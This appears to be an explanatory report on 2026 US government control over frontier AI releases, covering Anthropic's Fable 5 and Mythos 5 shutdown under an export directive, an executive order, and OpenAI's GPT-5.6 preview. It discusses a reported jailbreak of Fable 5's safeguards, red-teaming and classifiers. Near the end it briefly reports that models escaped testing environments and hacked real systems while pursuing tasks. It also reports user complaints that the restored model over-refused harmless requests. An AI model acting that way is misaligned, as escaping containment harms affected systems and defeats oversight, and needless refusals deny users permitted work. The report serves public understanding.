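# Press and public reaction to government control over the release of frontier AI models

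## How a government can change when an AI model is released

In the United States, companies decide when to release their AI models, and no federal law requires them to ask permission first. For years the government did little more than test the models that companies chose to share. Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration went further, without relying on any law written for AI. It objected to one company's plan to give more customers a powerful model, created a voluntary review process by executive order, issued a trade order that led the same company to switch off two models for everyone, and asked a second company to hold back a launch.

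Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer can release a new one to everyone on the same day, or it can use a staggered release, giving access first to a small group and later to everyone. In a pre-release review, a government or an outside body tests the model before the public can use it, but the company still decides whether to release it. Under a licensing regime, a company needs government permission to sell its product, as drug makers need the approval of the Food and Drug Administration for new medicines. A licensing regime is "de facto" if no law requires permission but companies must act as if one did. Much of the dispute in 2026 was over whether the United States had slid into a de facto licensing regime. This is hard to tell from a launch, because a staggered release looks the same from outside whether the company chose it out of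 caution or the government requested or ordered it.

### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carried out the year's first staggered release on its own initiative. On 7 April it unveiled Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. *Project Glasswing*, the company's page about the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme.

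The release was limited because Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Finding these flaws can help defenders repair a system or attackers break into it, and the limited release gave defenders a head start. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026), the reasoning was that a public release would have endangered critical infrastructure.

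Then Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. Members of the administration told the company that they disagreed, according to *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson, Bloomberg, 30 April), which relied on one official who asked for anonymity. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the objections concerned security and computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the objection about computing power, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson added that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing more parties in.

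White House officials objected to the expansion in private, but no published order forbade it, so the evidence does not support the accounts that say the White House blocked it. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 2 June that 150 more entities in 15 countries would join. If the objection delayed the expansion, the delay lasted about five weeks. Still, Anthropic had declared its own product too dangerous for general sale, the White House had formed a view on who should have it, and no rule established which of them had the final say.

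### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The mildest tool is a voluntary testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and adjusted its priorities, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the new priorities, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, a week after the news about Mythos.

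Under such an agreement, a company gives CAISI a model before launch, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what it can do, not just how often it refuses. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST's notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased. The evaluations focus on what the office calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

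CAISI can hold a company only to what it has agreed to, and a company can decline to sign an agreement. Officials who see an alarming test result cannot use it to block a release. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, also noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reports of the tests.

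Officials go a step further when they informally ask a company to delay a model's launch or limit who gets it. The clearest case came in June, when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company for such a limit before a launch.

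A company can legally refuse a government request about when to release a model. When OpenAI launched GPT 5.6 more widely in July, Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quoted a White House official as saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and reported the official's statement that timing was entirely up to the companies. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that companies can really refuse. She told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, a company has no room to withhold cooperation. Gao (高, 2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, quoted her as calling the administration's approach a "soft compliance system".

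That reading has some basis. In February the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two weeks before the request to OpenAI, the Commerce Department showed that it could do much more than make requests.

Commerce used an export control directive, an order under US export law that bars giving a product to foreign nationals without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require such a licence for goods, software and technology, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can act without first publishing a general rule by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*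 describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade with China but the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

Once the letter arrives, the company must obtain a licence or stop. A wilful breach of the Act is a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export. The company may negotiate or go to court, but these penalties give it strong reason to obey in the meantime.

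A directive of this kind does not, on its face, restrict American customers. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everybody. An online service that does not know its users' nationality can hardly comply any other way, so a trade rule about foreigners in effect withdraws the model from American customers too.

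Export law may not reach this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identified two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not easily justify requiring a licence for every foreigner. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the opposite position on software that customers use over the internet. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

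A statutory power to block releases would remove that doubt. Congress would name an agency, define the models and dangers covered, and allow the agency to stop a release. A company that launched anyway would break the law and face the statute's penalties. Under a full licensing regime, every covered model would stay off the market until the agency approved it. If the agency could only step in against particular models, a company could launch unless the agency intervened.

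The United States has neither. The bills that the Congressional Research Service described in July would mandate testing before release or set rules for transparency and assessment, but an agency that can require a test cannot necessarily act on the result. Anthropic wants the law to go further. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the directive, it backed a government power to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and complained that the directive met no such standard. A statute would be the strongest of these instruments, but it would also bind officials most, since they would have to justify a decision against published criteria, which they do not have to do for a private letter or a telephone call.

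### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is at the weak end of this range. Trump signed it after a postponement, and its review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Much of the order is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers releases, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

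The process has three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no definition. Officials must develop a classified test of how well models carry out advanced cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides where the threshold lies.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
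3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" that get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that need better cyber defences.

The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a window before public release. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so a developer that followed the whole process could keep a model from the public for well over a month. In effect, the order turns Anthropic's staggered release in April into a template, with the government as the first user.

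Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies and states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. The order did not restrict the export law powers that Commerce used ten days later.

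Companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, judged that the framework could prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", since a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Congressional Research Service worried instead that major developers might decline, leaving their models unexamined. Both concerns are reasonable, but outsiders have had little information with which to judge them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. The next day officials privately briefed more than ten companies on it. Gao reported that the framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and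 modify, and that some participants were unsure whether the text was final. More than a month later the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory for companies that trained the largest models. They had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the results of safety tests. The order applied above a public threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, or less for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. His own order seeks access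 to the model itself, which Biden's did not, but companies are not required to provide it. Neither order gave officials the power to stop a launch.

### Timeline

The June directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In the autumn the administration turned to a broader voluntary pact with the industry (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*) and a new White House body (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It also began a campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). CAISI became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the new title of its NIST web page.

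| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Security Boulevard |
| 29 April | An official confirms that the White House opposes access for about 70 more organisations | Lowenkron and Anderson |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
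| 12 June | Commerce issues its export control directive; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group; Commerce exempts some Mythos 5 users | Mayer Brown |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the directive | Digital Policy Alert |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 publicly | Axios |
| 3 August | The White House calls its voluntary framework complete and keeps it secret | Constantin |
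| 4 August | Officials review the framework with AI companies | Gao |
| Late September | Trump presents a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and renames AI "Super Intelligence" | TechSpot |
| October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | TechRadar |
| November | CAISI's web page carries the name CAISSI | NIST |

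## The two US interventions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block answers that look like help with a cyberattack. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This would frustrate users, but it would make it harder for a dangerous request to get through.

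Anthropic had told US officials the launch date several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had also spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal one works for a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works only for some specific behaviour. Much of the argument that followed was about how worried to be about a narrow jailbreak.

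Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon's supply chain designation in February had grown out of a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune, Herrera and Nolan (2026) add a newer grievance that the Washington Post had reported. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. By the Post's account, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which would mean that some officials wanted the controls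 before they had heard of any jailbreak.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, which they used to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

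That version, which Herrera and Nolan attribute to two sources familiar with Amazon, makes a serious step look almost accidental. Axios reported a more deliberate effort, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Washington time in which the company was told to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left the models up. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at Trump's direction, then told Anthropic's chief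 executive, Dario Amodei, by phone that the company had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), state that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive. According to reports from that week, the 90-minute deadline applied to the telephone demand, which had no legal force. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore had a little over four hours between the 1 p.m. call and a binding order, and the government had about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter.

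News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. The letter's central requirement was a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no reason why the restriction was necessary.

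### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with any entity incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic already kept its products out of China, so it could presumably have blocked connections from other countries, but that would have dealt with only part of the order. A German engineer on a temporary visa in Boston connects from the same place as American colleagues, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

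Business customers made the problem worse because many of them build Claude into their own software, so Anthropic receives requests from a company's program rather than a logged-in person. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for such customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that foreign employees and contractors might be using the models indirectly through sales platforms, coding tools or automated agents. A passport check at Anthropic's login page would have missed them. Because the letter included criminal penalties and no grace period, the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everybody. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

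Officials seem to have wanted this outcome. After reading the letter and realising that the company would have to take the models offline, Amodei called Lutnick back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The account comes from one unnamed US official in Axios, but it fits the demand earlier that day to take the models down, which did not distinguish foreign users from American ones. The nationality rule gave the government a legal means to get the models withdrawn after its demand by telephone had failed.

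### The dispute over Anthropic's refusal

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's "AI czar", set out the government's case on X on 13 June. He wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" issued the control after Amodei refused. Sacks found it odd that Anthropic, which had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, would call a route into those abilities minor. He also denied any connection with the earlier quarrels, and said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had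 patched the jailbreak.

In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in the jailbreak demonstration it had reviewed were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It disagreed that this justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop the release of nearly every new frontier model, because no developer can yet make one that resists all jailbreaks. The company called the affair a misunderstanding and apologised to customers.

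Anthropic later ran fuller tests, in which less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5 from its smallest model line, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Both sides agree that officials asked for action before they sent the letter and that Anthropic did not take it, but they disagree about what the jailbreak proved. Sacks treated it as a gap in the safeguards between the public and Mythos, which was serious regardless of what the first user obtained through it. Anthropic examined what the jailbreak had produced and found nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. On that narrower question the public evidence favours Anthropic, because anyone with access to the report could repeat its comparison, and officials offered no test results in reply. The evidence does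 not settle whether a more determined user could have got further by the same route.

Anthropic found outside support from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who helped the Defense Department create its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws. After Anthropic showed her Amazon's report, she told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents warranted, and that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution about her assessment. The administration responded by casting her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but that label has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

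Officials may also have acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, attributed this account to a person familiar with the matter. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspicion in its conversations about the jailbreak. If it did influence officials, patching Fable 5 could not have resolved their concern, because Mythos was a separate product with a separate list of users.

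The fullest official explanation came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said such a letter does not require. On Kessler's account, testers had less than a day to examine Amazon's finding, unless they relied on work from before the launch.

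### The open letter of 14 June

Two days after the shutdown, security specialists published an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised it. Axios counted nearly 150 signatures from security leaders by 16 June. Spencer Fane mentions more than 80 cybersecurity executives, which may be an earlier or narrower count. The signatories told the government that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had reported in Anthropic's.

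One of the groups that helped to draft it, AI Village, gave its reasons in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). The group, which has run public contests in breaking AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference, accepted that states may regulate their companies and said it understood Lutnick's worry, since its own events had shown how guardrails fail. But it argued that if every model can be jailbroken, a rule that demands perfect resistance cannot be applied consistently and hits whichever company officials happen to look at. AI Village asked for a more transparent and technically grounded process, with advice from security researchers before the government takes away tools that defenders use. It also pointed out that many of the volunteers who maintain the world's shared software are not American.

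Stamos was blunter, telling Axios that the administration had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That went further than the directive, which applied to only two models. But developers could reasonably fear such a precedent, because the reported behaviour was close to what security teams do every day and Lutnick had not said which behaviour was acceptable.

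On 18 June four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had measured other companies' models against the same standard, when it first told Anthropic of its concerns, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

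### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the first weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder, had several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The press reported at the time that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think is impossible with current methods.

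Anthropic first tried to show that it had already resolved the problem, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, so its engineers made more. The heads of the agencies involved then gave their approval one by one. The Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office took part in the discussions, and one source said a single technical issue would normally involve far less of the government.

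On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under control. Officials could vet a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure but not the public, which may explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

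Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter addressed to Brown and not to Amodei. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but many of the partners waiting for Mythos 5, including those abroad, had to wait longer. According to Spencer Fane, the letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke these commitments. The letter contains no test for deciding when either has happened, and no right to a hearing.

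Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to the company, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first round of fixes, but both may be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards and still wanted this gap closed. On the day the restrictions were lifted, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

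Anthropic promised more than Lutnick's three points required on their face. It agreed to give government testers earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to lend them staff and computing power, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Judging by Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first criterion. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 12 June, they would at least have been arguing about the same measure of severity.

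### Complaints about the restored model

Fable 5 was more restricted when customers got it back. Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often, and within days users were complaining that it did. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that some users also found that the model refused basic biology questions. Others objected to the price, because subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and after a short period would have to buy credits to use it at all.

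Only the first complaint follows clearly from the government's intervention. The negotiations were about cybersecurity, and Fable 5 had carried restrictions on biology since its launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August loosened these restrictions and cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The software developer Simon Willison thought the pricing plan came from a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic retreated from the plan on 20 July, when it began including Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions, still at half of the usage limits. Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) attributes this change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

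### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

By then, the government had also intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, and officials had been able to preview its abilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that any model of that calibre would get the same treatment. An administration official had similarly said on the night of Anthropic's shutdown that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government.

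Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the plan at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June. He discussed the model with Lutnick the same day, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In a memo on Thursday, first reported by the technology news site The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He added that the company had told the government this was not its preferred long-term approach.

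The preview opened on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 back for selected organisations. It covered the whole GPT-5.6 family: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of initial partners at 20. OpenAI described the government's role more softly in public than Altman had in his memo to staff. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to a group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report a later account from the company that falls between the two: OpenAI shared names, and the government gave feedback. That leaves it unclear whether officials ever turned a customer down. In all three versions, officials learned who the customers were while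 access was still limited. Altman's memo, written for the people who had to carry out the plan, is the plainest of the three.

OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, while the administration worked out a repeatable process under the executive order. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* cited a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said OpenAI was unhappy about the delay but believed it was temporary.

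OpenAI's own test results did not require so strict a limit. The company reported that Sol stayed below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. However, OpenAI said that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release, so it might have staggered the launch somewhat anyway. It only attributed the restriction to a small, named group at the start to the government.

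CAISI ran more tests over the next eleven days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI announced the launch that night. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed the general release on Thursday 9 July. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others. Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next model to go through more smoothly.

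The White House denied that it had cleared anything. The official who told Axios that OpenAI didn't need permission also said that tests and meetings were voluntary and that the executive order ruled out compulsory licensing. This was accurate as a description of the law on GPT-5.6, since nobody had sent OpenAI an order, but it fits poorly with how the people involved talked. Altman had told staff that the government was approving customers. OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Smillie. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic a week earlier, he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

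### The two interventions compared

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding directive with criminal and civil penalties | Request that the company could lawfully refuse |
| Notice | About four hours from the 1 p.m. call to the order, three days after launch | Talks began weeks before launch |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Length | 18 days of controls; Fable 5 returned on 1 July | 13 days from limited preview to general release |
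| Route back to the market | New classifier, tests by CAISI and the NSA, agency approvals, recorded commitments, a letter from Lutnick | CAISI tests, meetings, undisclosed changes, a "green light" that the White House denied giving |

The difference in notice between the two interventions did more damage than the difference in length. Anthropic had to withdraw a working product from customers who had already built it into their own systems, and one of them, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government. OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a model they had never had. It is uncertain whether the request delayed them by 13 days, because OpenAI never said when it would otherwise have opened GPT-5.6 to everybody.

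Neither company knew what criteria the government was using. The closest thing to a standard was a remark by unnamed officials that models at the level of Mythos need the government's attention. This compared models with one company's product on an unpublished scale, so a developer could not apply it to its own model in advance. OpenAI had published a threshold and reported that Sol fell below it, but this did not change the request.

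An order and a request differ legally, but the difference narrowed once companies had seen the order. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," a person familiar with the matter told Axios on the night that Fable 5 went offline, predicting that companies would not defy the White House. OpenAI's behaviour does not confirm that prediction, because the company was already cooperating before 12 June and had its own reasons for caution. Kessler's testimony is better evidence of the administration's view. The White House had called the path in the executive order voluntary. The following week, in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path.

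## Company delays and the White House accord, September to December 2026

In June the US government held back models that their developers wanted to release, but by the autumn developers were holding back models themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the government order pauses, while President Trump resisted binding rules.

The shift followed a summer of accidents. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked real systems while trying to complete a task, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In June, officials had feared that users would get past a model's safeguards, but these accidents happened during the companies' own tests, where a limit on customers would not have prevented them.

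OpenAI was the first company to slow down. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and added security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pausing training doesn't remove existing products, so customers would notice only if later models were delayed.

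### Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's reply

In September Amodei published a three-step plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he restated it two months later in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

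He asked for a slower pace, not a halt. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

On 10 June, two days before the export control directive, Amodei had already argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power applies when a company is ready to deploy a model, but by September he also wanted governments to influence how fast companies develop models.

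On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). In August, his adviser David Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Axios had predicted in June that critics would also accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to secure its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

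The delays that followed somewhat weaken the charge about marketing, since a company that holds back a model loses time to its rivals. They weaken the charge about dominance less, because a company can sincerely believe in rules that are easier for a large developer to meet than for a small one.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

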